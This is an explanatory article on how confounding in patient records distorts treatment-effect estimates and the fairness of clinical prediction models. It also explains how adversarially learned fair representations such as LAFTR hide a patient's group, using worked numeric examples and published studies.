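# Confounding of treatment and outcome in medical data, and adversarially learned fair representations

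## Basic ideas of confounding, treatment effects and fair prediction

Confounding distorts the apparent effect of a treatment. It arises when another variable influences both which patients receive the treatment and how those patients fare, so that treated and untreated patients already differ before the treatment starts. It is common in medical records because doctors do not assign treatments at random. They consider severity, age and frailty, and a patient's race, sex or income can also affect the decision. A prediction model trained on such records can reproduce the distortion. It may overestimate or underestimate a treatment's effect, and it may serve some groups of patients worse than others.

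Machine-learning researchers have proposed a remedy for the unfairness that changes how a model represents patients. They train one neural network to summarise each patient as a list of numbers and another, the adversary, to predict the patient's group from that list. The first network is also trained to make the adversary's predictions fail. The resulting lists are called adversarially learned fair representations. An open question about their medical use is whether hiding a patient's group also corrects for how the group affected the patient's treatment. Answering it requires a few definitions from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, and a few from the study of fair prediction.

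### The variables and the causal graph

Four variables describe each patient. X is the set of features in the patient's record that a model may use, such as laboratory values, diagnoses or a scan. A is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which a model's behaviour should not unfairly depend. To keep the arithmetic simple, A takes only the values 0 and 1, which mark two groups of patients. T is the treatment, equal to 1 if the patient received it and 0 if not. Y is the outcome, which in the examples below is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise.

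A confounder is a variable that influences both the treatment given and the outcome, and so distorts the apparent effect of the treatment. Severity of illness is a standard example. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, consider 20 heart patients. Of the 13 who received a transplant, seven died (54%), and of the seven who did not, three died (43%), so transplants look harmful. But nine of the 12 patients in critical condition received a transplant, compared with four of the other eight. After adjusting for condition, the risk of death is 50% with or without a transplant. The apparent harm arose entirely because sicker patients were more likely to receive a transplant.

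A sensitive attribute can confound treatment and outcome, as severity does. A causal graph shows this by drawing each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from the sensitive attribute A to the treatment T, from A to the outcome Y, and from T to Y. The arrow from A to T covers all the ways group membership affects who gets treated, such as through a doctor's habits, a patient's insurance or the distance to a clinic. The arrow from A to Y covers all the ways it affects recovery other than through this treatment, which may include later diagnosis, other illnesses, worse housing or, for age and sex, biology. The arrow from T to Y is the effect of the treatment itself, which is what a doctor wants to measure.

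The graph thus connects T and Y in two ways, by the direct arrow and by a path from T back to A and then to Y. The association between T and Y in raw data combines both. In *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) give the example of young people who are more likely both to choose a treatment and to recover. A model that learns only the association between treatment and recovery will attribute some of the benefit of youth to the treatment.

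A hidden confounder, U, has arrows into T and Y, as A does, but is missing from the data. Madras and colleagues name socioeconomic status as a likely hidden confounder because it is hard to measure and affects both care and health. The data often include a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about an unrecorded one, as a postcode does about income.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

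Predicting an outcome means estimating a quantity such as P(Y=1 | T=t, X=x), the share of past patients with features x and treatment t who recovered. A doctor choosing a treatment instead needs the share who would recover if all patients with features x received t. The two numbers can differ a great deal, because the patients who received t in the past may be unlike the rest in ways that the features do not capture.

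In *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use different notation for observing a treatment and intervening to give it. P(Y=1 | T=1) is the recovery rate among people who happened to get the treatment. P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) is the recovery rate the whole population would have if someone intervened to treat everyone. Conditioning on T=1 selects a subset of patients without changing anyone's treatment, whereas do(T=1) changes who gets treated. Their example is ice cream sales and violent crime, which are correlated because both rise in hot weather. Days with low sales have less crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not reduce it.

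The operation do(T=t) deletes every arrow that points into T on the graph and fixes T at the value t. A then no longer affects who gets treated, which removes the non-causal path between T and Y through A. A randomised trial has the same effect because it assigns the drug at random, so P(Y | T=t) and P(Y | do(T=t)) are equal in such a trial. The average treatment effect is the difference P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(T=0)).

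This distinction matters for risk calculators such as QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) point out that its developers started from people who were not taking statins but ignored any statins that those people began later. The figure is therefore the risk under usual care, in which some patients will start statins. A doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment, and uses it to decide who needs statins, will underestimate some patients' untreated risk and undertreat them. The figure is valid as a risk under usual care, but only where doctors prescribe much as they did in the original data. In the field that the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* covers, most clinical models also estimate a patient's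 prognosis under the care that patients actually received, and a high predicted risk does not establish that a given therapy would help.

### A treatment that two groups receive unequally

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same illness, 1,000 in each of two groups. Doctors gave a drug to 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. In group 0, 90% of treated patients and 80% of untreated patients recovered. In group 1, the rates were 60% and 50%.

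| | Received the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not receive it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 800 | 720 (90%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Group 1 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| Both groups | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 1,000 | 560 (56%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in each group, but the bottom row shows a difference of 28 points, with 84% of treated patients recovering against 56% of untreated ones. The other 18 points arise because group 0 makes up 80% of the treated patients but only 20% of the untreated ones. Group 0's recovery rate is 30 points higher than group 1's with or without the drug, so this 60-point difference in make-up adds 0.6 × 30 = 18 points.

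The 84% is correct as a prediction. A treated patient drawn at random from these records has an 84% chance of having recovered, and a model that outputs this number will do well on any test set from the same hospital. The number is wrong only as an estimate of what the drug would do for a patient who is not getting it.

Adjustment recovers the right answer. It means comparing treated and untreated patients within each level of the confounder, then averaging over the levels. The formula is

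P(Y | do(T=t)) = Σₐ P(Y | T=t, A=a) P(A=a)

where the sum runs over the values of A. Each group makes up half of the patients, so the recovery rate if everyone took the drug is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 75%. The rate if nobody took it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. The difference is the true 10 points.

The formula for the raw comparison is P(Y | T=t) = Σₐ P(Y | T=t, A=a) P(A=a | T=t). It contains the same recovery rates as the adjusted formula, but it weights each group by its share among the patients who got treatment t instead of its share in the whole population. Pearl and colleagues derive the adjusted formula from the altered graph, in which no arrow enters T. The probability of Y in that graph is a weighted sum over the groups. Since A no longer influences T, the weight of each group is P(A=a), which is the same as before the arrow was deleted. Deleting the arrow also doesn't change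 how patients in a given group respond to a given treatment, so the rates P(Y | T=t, A=a) carry over from the original data. An analyst can therefore calculate every term in the adjusted formula's sum from the records.

An equivalent method reweights the patients instead of the groups. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability that someone in the same group received the same treatment. One in five members of group 1 were treated, so each of the 200 treated members counts five times, and together they represent 1,000 people. Four in five members of group 0 were treated, so each of the 800 counts 1.25 times, and they also represent 1,000 people. The reweighted treated patients are half group 0 and half group 1, and 1,500 of the 2,000 recover, which is again 75%. Hernán and Robins call this inverse probability weighting and prove that it gives the same result as the formula above.

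In this example confounding only inflated a real benefit, but it can reverse the sign of an effect. In a drug study that Pearl and colleagues analyse, sex influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. The drug appears harmful when men and women are analysed together, but after adjusting for sex, the recovery rates are 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without.

### When adjustment works

The formula gives the causal effect only under certain conditions, which Hernán and Robins call "often heroic" for data from ordinary care rather than an experiment.

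There must be no hidden confounders. Within each level of A, the treated and untreated patients must be alike in everything else that affects recovery, a condition called exchangeability. If doctors in group 1 gave the drug to the fitter patients, some or all of the 10-point gap between 60% and 50% would reflect fitness, and adjusting for A would not remove that part. Hernán and Robins describe doctors who, unknown to the investigators, prefer to transplant hearts into nonsmokers; adjusting for severity does not remove the confounding by smoking. No one can check this condition from the data, because that would require knowing how the untreated patients would have fared with the treatment, which the records do not show. Investigators can make the assumption more plausible by measuring more variables, but they have to defend it with medical knowledge.

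Every level of the confounder must also contain some treated and some untreated patients. An analyst can often check this condition, called positivity, by counting. The example meets it, although the estimate for treated members of group 1 is based on only 200 patients. When treatment is extremely unequal, the data needed to measure the consequences of that inequality are missing. If doctors had never given the drug to group 1, for example, there would be no data to estimate P(Y=1 | T=1, A=1), and any value a model produced would be an extrapolation from group 0.

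Finally, the treatment must be well defined, so that "treated" means the same thing for everyone in the comparison. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a study of paracetamol for chronic pain in which some participants take one dose a week and others take one a day. In the two-group example, if group 1 received the drug at a lower dose or later in the illness, the 60% and the 90% would refer to different treatments.

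Adjusting for more variables does not always improve an estimate. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure at the end of the study lies on the path from treatment to outcome, and comparing only patients with equal final blood pressure removes part of the effect being studied. The back-door criterion of Pearl and colleagues is to adjust for variables that the treatment does not influence and that together block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. In the three-arrow graph, A alone meets this criterion, but it no longer does if there is also a hidden confounder U.

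### How much of a gap comes from treatment

The table is also relevant to fairness between the groups. In group 0, 880 of 1,000 patients recovered (88%), compared with 520 of 1,000 in group 1 (52%). A group's base rate is the share of its members who have a given outcome, so the base rates of recovery differ by 36 percentage points.

Some of that gap exists because doctors treated group 1 less often. Had 80% of group 1 received the drug, its recovery rate would have been 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 58%. So 6 of the 36 points come from unequal treatment, and equal treatment would have led to 60 more recoveries per thousand patients in group 1. The remaining 30 points correspond to the arrow from A to Y, and equal use of this drug would not remove them. They may reflect other kinds of unequal care or hidden confounders, so they should not be read as a natural difference between the groups. We cannot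 tell from the table which explanation is right.

The split is unambiguous because the drug adds 10 points in both groups. If the drug helped one group more than the other, the share attributed to unequal treatment would depend on which group's treatment rate was used as the standard. Either way, the calculation needs T. Someone who had only each patient's group and outcome would see 88% and 52% but could not find the 6 points.

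### Three criteria for fair prediction

Researchers who study fair prediction usually start from only the group, the outcome and the model's prediction. Let Ŷ be a yes-or-no prediction, and S a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of the outcome.

Demographic parity means equal rates of positive predictions across groups:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1)

A model that selects patients for a home-visit programme satisfies it if it selects the same share of women as of men.

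Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=y), for y = 0 and y = 1

A sepsis alarm satisfies equalized odds if it goes off equally often for Black and white patients who develop sepsis, and equally often for Black and white patients who do not.

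Calibration by group means that a score can be taken at face value in every group:

P(Y=1 | S=s, A=a) = s, for every score s and group a

Equal calibration means that, in every group, about 20% of the patients given a predicted risk of, for example, 20% have the outcome. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) lists this criterion for clinicians.

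Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender, to use their setting, could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. Parity also rules out a perfect model whenever the base rates differ. In the two-group example, a model that correctly predicted every patient's outcome would predict recovery for 88% of group 0 and 52% of group 1. It would violate parity but satisfy equalized odds, because it would make no errors in either group.

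Real models make errors, and then the criteria conflict. Suppose a model gives each of the 2,000 patients the recovery rate in the matching cell of the table: 90%, 80%, 60% or 50%. Its scores are calibrated in both groups by construction. If a doctor predicts recovery for everyone with a score above 55%, the prediction covers all of group 0 but only the 200 treated patients in group 1, or 20% of that group, so demographic parity fails. Equalized odds also fails, because the doctor predicted recovery for all the patients in group 0 who recovered, but for only 120 of the 520, or 23%, in group 1. A model that gives every patient the hospital average of 70% satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds because it treats everyone alike. However, its score is too low for group 0 and too high for group 1, and it is of no use to a doctor.

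Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration within groups. The other two, which generalise equal error rates, are that people who have the outcome should receive the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. A version of the theorem holds when a score meets the conditions approximately. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, stress that applying a single cut-off to calibrated scores generally produces decisions that no longer mean the same thing in each group. In the example above, among patients for whom the doctor predicts recovery, 88% recover in group 0 and 60% in group 1.

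The same pattern appears in intensive-care data. Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Fairmetrics*, used records of 1,776 patients with respiratory failure to demonstrate a software package. They trained a model on 700 patients to predict death within 28 days and tested it on the rest. It predicted death for 17% of women and 8% of men. It missed 38% of deaths among women and 62% among men, and its false alarm rate was 8% for women and 3% for men. It therefore violated both demographic parity and equalized odds. But its predictions of death were about equally reliable, correct for 62% of the women and 66% of the men who received one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Whether the model is fair to men depends on which of these figures one thinks should be equal.

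Those intensive-care records also state whether each patient had an arterial catheter, which is a treatment decision. The fairness figures do not use this information, because none of the three criteria contains T. Hardt and colleagues' criterion depends only on the joint statistics of the outcome, the prediction and the sensitive attribute. They showed that situations with quite different causes, and different intuitive verdicts on fairness, can have the same joint statistics. A model that gives every patient in group 1 a 52% chance of recovery is calibrated for that group, whether or not some of those patients went without a drug that would have helped them.

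### Representations

Deleting the sensitive attribute A from the data, the simplest approach, does not stop a model from using it. Hardt and colleagues explain that other features encode the same information, so a network can still infer A from them. For example, height and haemoglobin are strong predictors of a patient's sex, and a postcode can reveal a good deal about race.

For this reason many methods act on the representation instead. A neural network first uses an encoder to turn a patient's data X into a list of numbers, the representation Z, and then computes the prediction from Z. For a chest X-ray, X might be a million pixel values and Z a few hundred numbers. These numbers have no names, but training has shaped them to be useful for the task. Two patients with similar representations will get similar predictions. If a patient's group can be inferred from Z, any predictor that uses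 Z can exploit that information, whether or not it was designed to. Removing all information about the group from Z prevents this for every such predictor.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced LAFTR, the best-known method for removing the sensitive attribute A from the representation Z. LAFTR trains the encoder against an adversary, but it has no treatment variable because its data consist only of X, A and Y. In the causal model that Madras and colleagues published in 2019, there is a treatment T and A is a confounder of treatment and outcome, but there is no adversary.

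## How confounded patient records mislead a prediction model

Like QRISK3, a model trained on ordinary patient records estimates risk under usual care. It therefore learns the effects of doctors' decisions along with the effects of disease, even if the data do not record the treatment. If Y=1 stands for death, the risk that such a model estimates for patients with features x is

P(Y=1 | X=x) = Σₜ P(Y=1 | T=t, X=x) P(T=t | X=x)

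The last factor is the share of these patients who got treatment t, which depends on medical practice.

### Treatment can hide a patient's risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, reached 0.77. Another method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

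A prediction model trained on pneumonia records learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die, although doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia. The rule described the data correctly, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment there brought their death rate below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because they were admitted.

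In a hypothetical example, pneumonia kills 20% of asthma patients without intensive care and 5% with it, and 90% of them receive it. Their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Among other patients, pneumonia kills 12% without intensive care and 8% with it, and only 10% receive it, so their recorded death rate is 11.6%. A model trained on these records would correctly predict a lower death rate for asthma patients. But someone deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without intensive care, which is 20% for asthma patients and 12% for the others.

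In the real case, the doctors inferred the explanation. Caruana's 2017 account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that they thought hospitals "probably" admitted most of these patients immediately. They also thought that people with asthma notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner, which would hide their risk in the same way.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks had learned other such patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to one of the project's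 datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

This harms the model's accuracy, but testing it on other patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same kind of care. It also becomes a fairness problem if the characteristic that attracts extra care is a sensitive attribute. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, if doctors treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a model could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend against admitting them.

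### Doctors treat some groups less

Some groups of patients receive less care than others with the same complaint. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, cite studies of this. In an observational study of chest pain, women were 2.5 times less likely than men to be referred to a cardiologist. A systematic review of US studies found that Black patients in emergency rooms were 40% less likely than white patients to receive pain medication. Yang and colleagues report only these relative differences, not the underlying rates, so the figures don't show how many patients missed out. Observational comparisons can also be confounded. If the women in the first study had milder symptoms on average, for instance, that would explain part of the gap.

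A randomised trial can rule out such differences between patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes one that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider. Those with a Black provider took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. The trial shows that the provider's race affected the care these patients received, though it did not test pain relief or cardiac referral.

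How unequal treatment affects a model depends on what the model predicts. A model trained to predict doctors' treatment choices T from X reproduces the inequality. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that decides who should receive heart medication and selects mostly men. Such a model could predict doctors' behaviour very accurately and still be unfair. A model trained to predict the outcome Y instead learns that the undertreated group has a worse prognosis, like the group that received the drug less often in the earlier two-group example. Its forecasts may be accurate under existing care, but a doctor could mistake the effects of undertreatment for more severe disease.

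A model also loses accuracy when it is used where care is organised differently. Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, trained deep networks on data in which the diagnosis was correlated with another variable, such as the hospital or the patient's race. In one of their scenarios, that variable also influenced the level of care. The networks relied on the correlation, and when it differed in the test data, their performance on real medical data fell by up to 50%. The drop was small when the correlation in the training data was weak.

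### The recorded label can measure access to care

Obermeyer and colleagues mainly studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's health costs in the next year. The health system in their study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

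Among 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same algorithm score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood sugar at the same score. But the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

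The algorithm was calibrated by group for cost but not for health, because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Cost measures the care a patient received, so the label was closer to the treatment T than to the outcome Y. A developer who checked accuracy only against the recorded costs would have missed this unfairness.

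Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this affected enrolment. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the proportion of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models, again without race, which differed only in the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

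| Label the model predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised their share to 26.9%.

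The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Changing the label to an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer to build improved labels into a future version.

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that the fault lay in the label, so a new statistical technique, such as one that decorrelates the inputs from race, was not required. However, a count of chronic conditions can miss undiagnosed illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, note that patients of low socioeconomic status may have less data in their records because they see doctors less often, and that models then perform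 worse for them. The new label may therefore still understate their needs.

### A forecast can change the outcome it predicts

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's forecasts also influence treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two cases. A forecast that a patient will probably return to hospital may prompt preventive help that keeps the patient at home, so the forecast looks wrong. A forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the forecast looks right.

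In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when a model can do such harm without any loss of AUROC. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the better forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

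Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours and the hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy. Survival was 60% for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones, so half of all patients survived. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, but without it only 20% of patients with fast tumours survive. Under the new policy, overall survival falls to 40%, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the two groups widens from 20 percentage points to 40. In the preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) found AUROC increases of more than 0.1 in some simulations of harmful policies.

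A change in AUROC after a model comes into use can mean either benefit or harm, depending on what doctors did before and who gets the treatment now.

| Earlier practice | New practice | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
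| Treat no one | Treat high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

These results from van Amsterdam and colleagues hold for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, an earlier treatment policy that was the same for everyone, and an unchanged mix of patients. Hospitals rarely meet these conditions, so they could not apply the table directly as a test, but it is still a warning about how to read AUROC.

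They also proved that if a model was calibrated on the old data and remains so after it starts to guide treatment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom treatment had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% would survive. A calibration check would reveal this gap, but if the hospital responds by retraining the model on the new data, the model will predict 20% and the check will no longer detect the harm.

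Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient goes without ECMO and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. They also describe the opposite problem with a model that warns of septic shock. When doctors act on the warnings and prevent the shock, the model appears to overestimate risk, so the hospital may abandon an effective model.

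These examples are hypothetical. The closest clinical evidence concerns doctors' own forecasts after severe brain injury. The scoping review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (2026) found that doctors often withdraw life support within days of admission, although they acknowledge that early forecasts are uncertain. In one study it cites, 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the Glasgow Coma Scale had a favourable outcome six months later. In some cases, doctors delayed withdrawal for organ donation and the patient recovered well. Nobody knows how often withdrawal causes a death that would not otherwise have happened, because nobody can observe how the patients who died would have fared on life support. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that a forecast can also be self-fulfilling when the patient would have died anyway,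 if acting on it changes only how the death comes about. A model trained on the records cannot distinguish these deaths from the ones that withdrawal caused.

Confounding harms both accuracy and fairness. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that if a group has received poor care in the past, an accurate model will forecast worse outcomes for it. If doctors then withhold effective treatment because of the forecast, they deepen the disadvantage and make the forecast come true.

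Balcarcel and colleagues recommend testing a model as one would a drug, by randomly choosing which hospitals or teams use it and comparing patients' outcomes with and without it. Such trials are slow and expensive. The same researchers also suggest models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. If such a model learns from ordinary records, its estimates rely on the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which would require hospitals to record which decisions the predictions affected.

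### Measuring bias when the records are biased

Confounding also makes it hard to tell whether a model is biased, as a dispute in *Nature Medicine* shows. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease for whom the model predicted the label "no finding", meaning no sign of disease.

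In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the rate of missed disease was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The same groups had lower rates of the opposite error, predicting disease in a patient whose record shows none. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively missing disease in these groups, since random noise would have increased both error rates. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, men and people over 80 had the highest rates of missed disease instead, although the figure for the over-80s was based on only 37 samples.

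Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences between the groups could produce the same pattern. In one of the collections, 7% of White women over 40 had no finding, compared with 15% of those under 40. For Black women the figures were 9% and 21%. A model that can infer age from the image will give younger patients a higher probability of "no finding". If the same cut-off applies to everyone, the model will then clear more young patients, whether they are sick or healthy. Underdiagnosis rises and false alarms fall, even if every label is correct. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest correcting this by reweighting the data or adjusting the cut-offs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued against separate cut-offs for each group, partly because small groups give unreliable estimates and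 racial categories have unclear boundaries.

Their other main objection concerns the labels. Suppose 100 patients in a group are sick, but doctors recorded disease in only 80 of them and "no finding" in the other 20. A model that detects disease in all 100 will not match the records for 20 patients and will appear to overdiagnose the group. A model that copies the doctors' mistakes will match every label and appear perfect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test data, so any such mistakes were in both. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that interpreting the gaps as underdiagnosis by the model requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct. In that case, the training labels are also largely correct, and the model could not have learned its bias from them.

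The software that extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports also made mistakes. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study sharing four authors with the 2021 study, had called such labels "silver" at best. It also warned that the collections came from hospitals with different kinds of patients, and that models can exploit those differences.

The objections show that the gaps alone are not enough to identify their cause, but they do not show that the gaps are harmless. When doctors underdiagnose a group, they record sick patients as healthy, not the reverse. So, apart from errors in extracting the labels, the patients recorded as sick whom the models cleared really were sick. Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the models are fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had written that their labels were not an unbiased ground truth, and that the models might be adding to a bias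 already in the records. A second letter, by Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022), was titled *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*, and the journal published one reply to both letters that year.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) used the same measure and found that underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The share of healthy X-rays also varies with age, so the objection about differences between groups applies here too. If those differences explain a gap, it harms fairness, and developers can reduce the harm by adjusting the cut-offs. If doctors mislabelled one group's X-rays, both accuracy and fairness suffer, and Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and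 perhaps the only one.

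## How an adversary trains a model to hide a patient's group

Bernhardt and colleagues suggested adjusting the cut-offs of X-ray models, but only someone who controls a model can do that. Many organisations that hold patient data do not build the models. A hospital group may supply records to a software company, which trains a model and sells it to other hospitals. LAFTR is a method for the data supplier. It transforms the records before release so that a model trained on them will treat two groups of patients alike, whatever its builder intends.

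### The data owner and the users

Madras and colleagues illustrate the setting with online advertising. A data owner sells information about people to a vendor, who uses it to sell predictions to advertisers. The owner cannot supervise every vendor, and some may be indifferent or adversarial. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and ignores fairness, while an adversarial vendor tries to discriminate. In medicine, a company that cared only about the accuracy of its readmission model would be indifferent, and an insurer that wanted to identify and avoid patients of one group would be adversarial.

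The owner solves this by releasing a representation Z instead of the patient's features X. Z should contain enough information for useful predictions, but too little about the sensitive attribute A for either kind of vendor to treat the groups differently.

### Four networks and one objective

LAFTR trains four neural networks together:

- The encoder, f, turns a patient's features X into the representation Z. It can also take A as an input.
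- The classifier, g, predicts the outcome Y from Z. It plays the part of the indifferent vendor.
- The decoder, k, tries to reconstruct X from Z and A.
- The adversary, h, tries to predict A from Z. It plays the part of the adversarial vendor.

The decoder receives A directly so that the encoder does not have to store A in Z for a good reconstruction. The encoder also receives A, because hiding a group can require knowing it. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) shows this with an artificial example. A model predicts an outcome from a person's group, 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement that is on average one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary training gives both inputs a weight of about 0.7. Training against an adversary gives the measurement a weight of 0.6 and the group a weight of −0.6. The model now subtracts the average difference between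 the groups from group 1's measurements, and the result has the same distribution in both groups.

The four networks in LAFTR share one objective:

L = α·L_C + β·L_Dec + γ·L_Adv

L_C is the classifier's error in predicting Y, and L_Dec is the decoder's error in reconstructing X. L_Adv is the adversary's score, which rises as the adversary gets better at telling the groups apart. Training adjusts the encoder, classifier and decoder to minimize L, and the adversary to maximize it.

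The owner chooses the multipliers α, β and γ. The adversary has no influence on the encoder when γ = 0, and a larger γ pushes the encoder harder to hide the group. An owner who knows which outcome the vendors will predict can set β to 0 and omit the decoder. If the vendors' tasks are unknown, the decoder is important, because Madras and colleagues found that without it the adversary removes any information irrelevant to Y.

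Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The encoder computes Z for a batch of 64 patients.
2. The adversary's weights stay fixed while the encoder, classifier and decoder take a small step that lowers L.
3. The weights of those three networks stay fixed while the adversary takes a small step that raises L. Only L_Adv depends on the adversary, so this step simply makes it better at recognising the group.

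In their experiments, Madras and colleagues trained the encoder this way for 1,000 passes through the training data. After training, the owner discards the classifier, decoder and adversary, and uses the encoder to produce Z for release.

### Where the method came from

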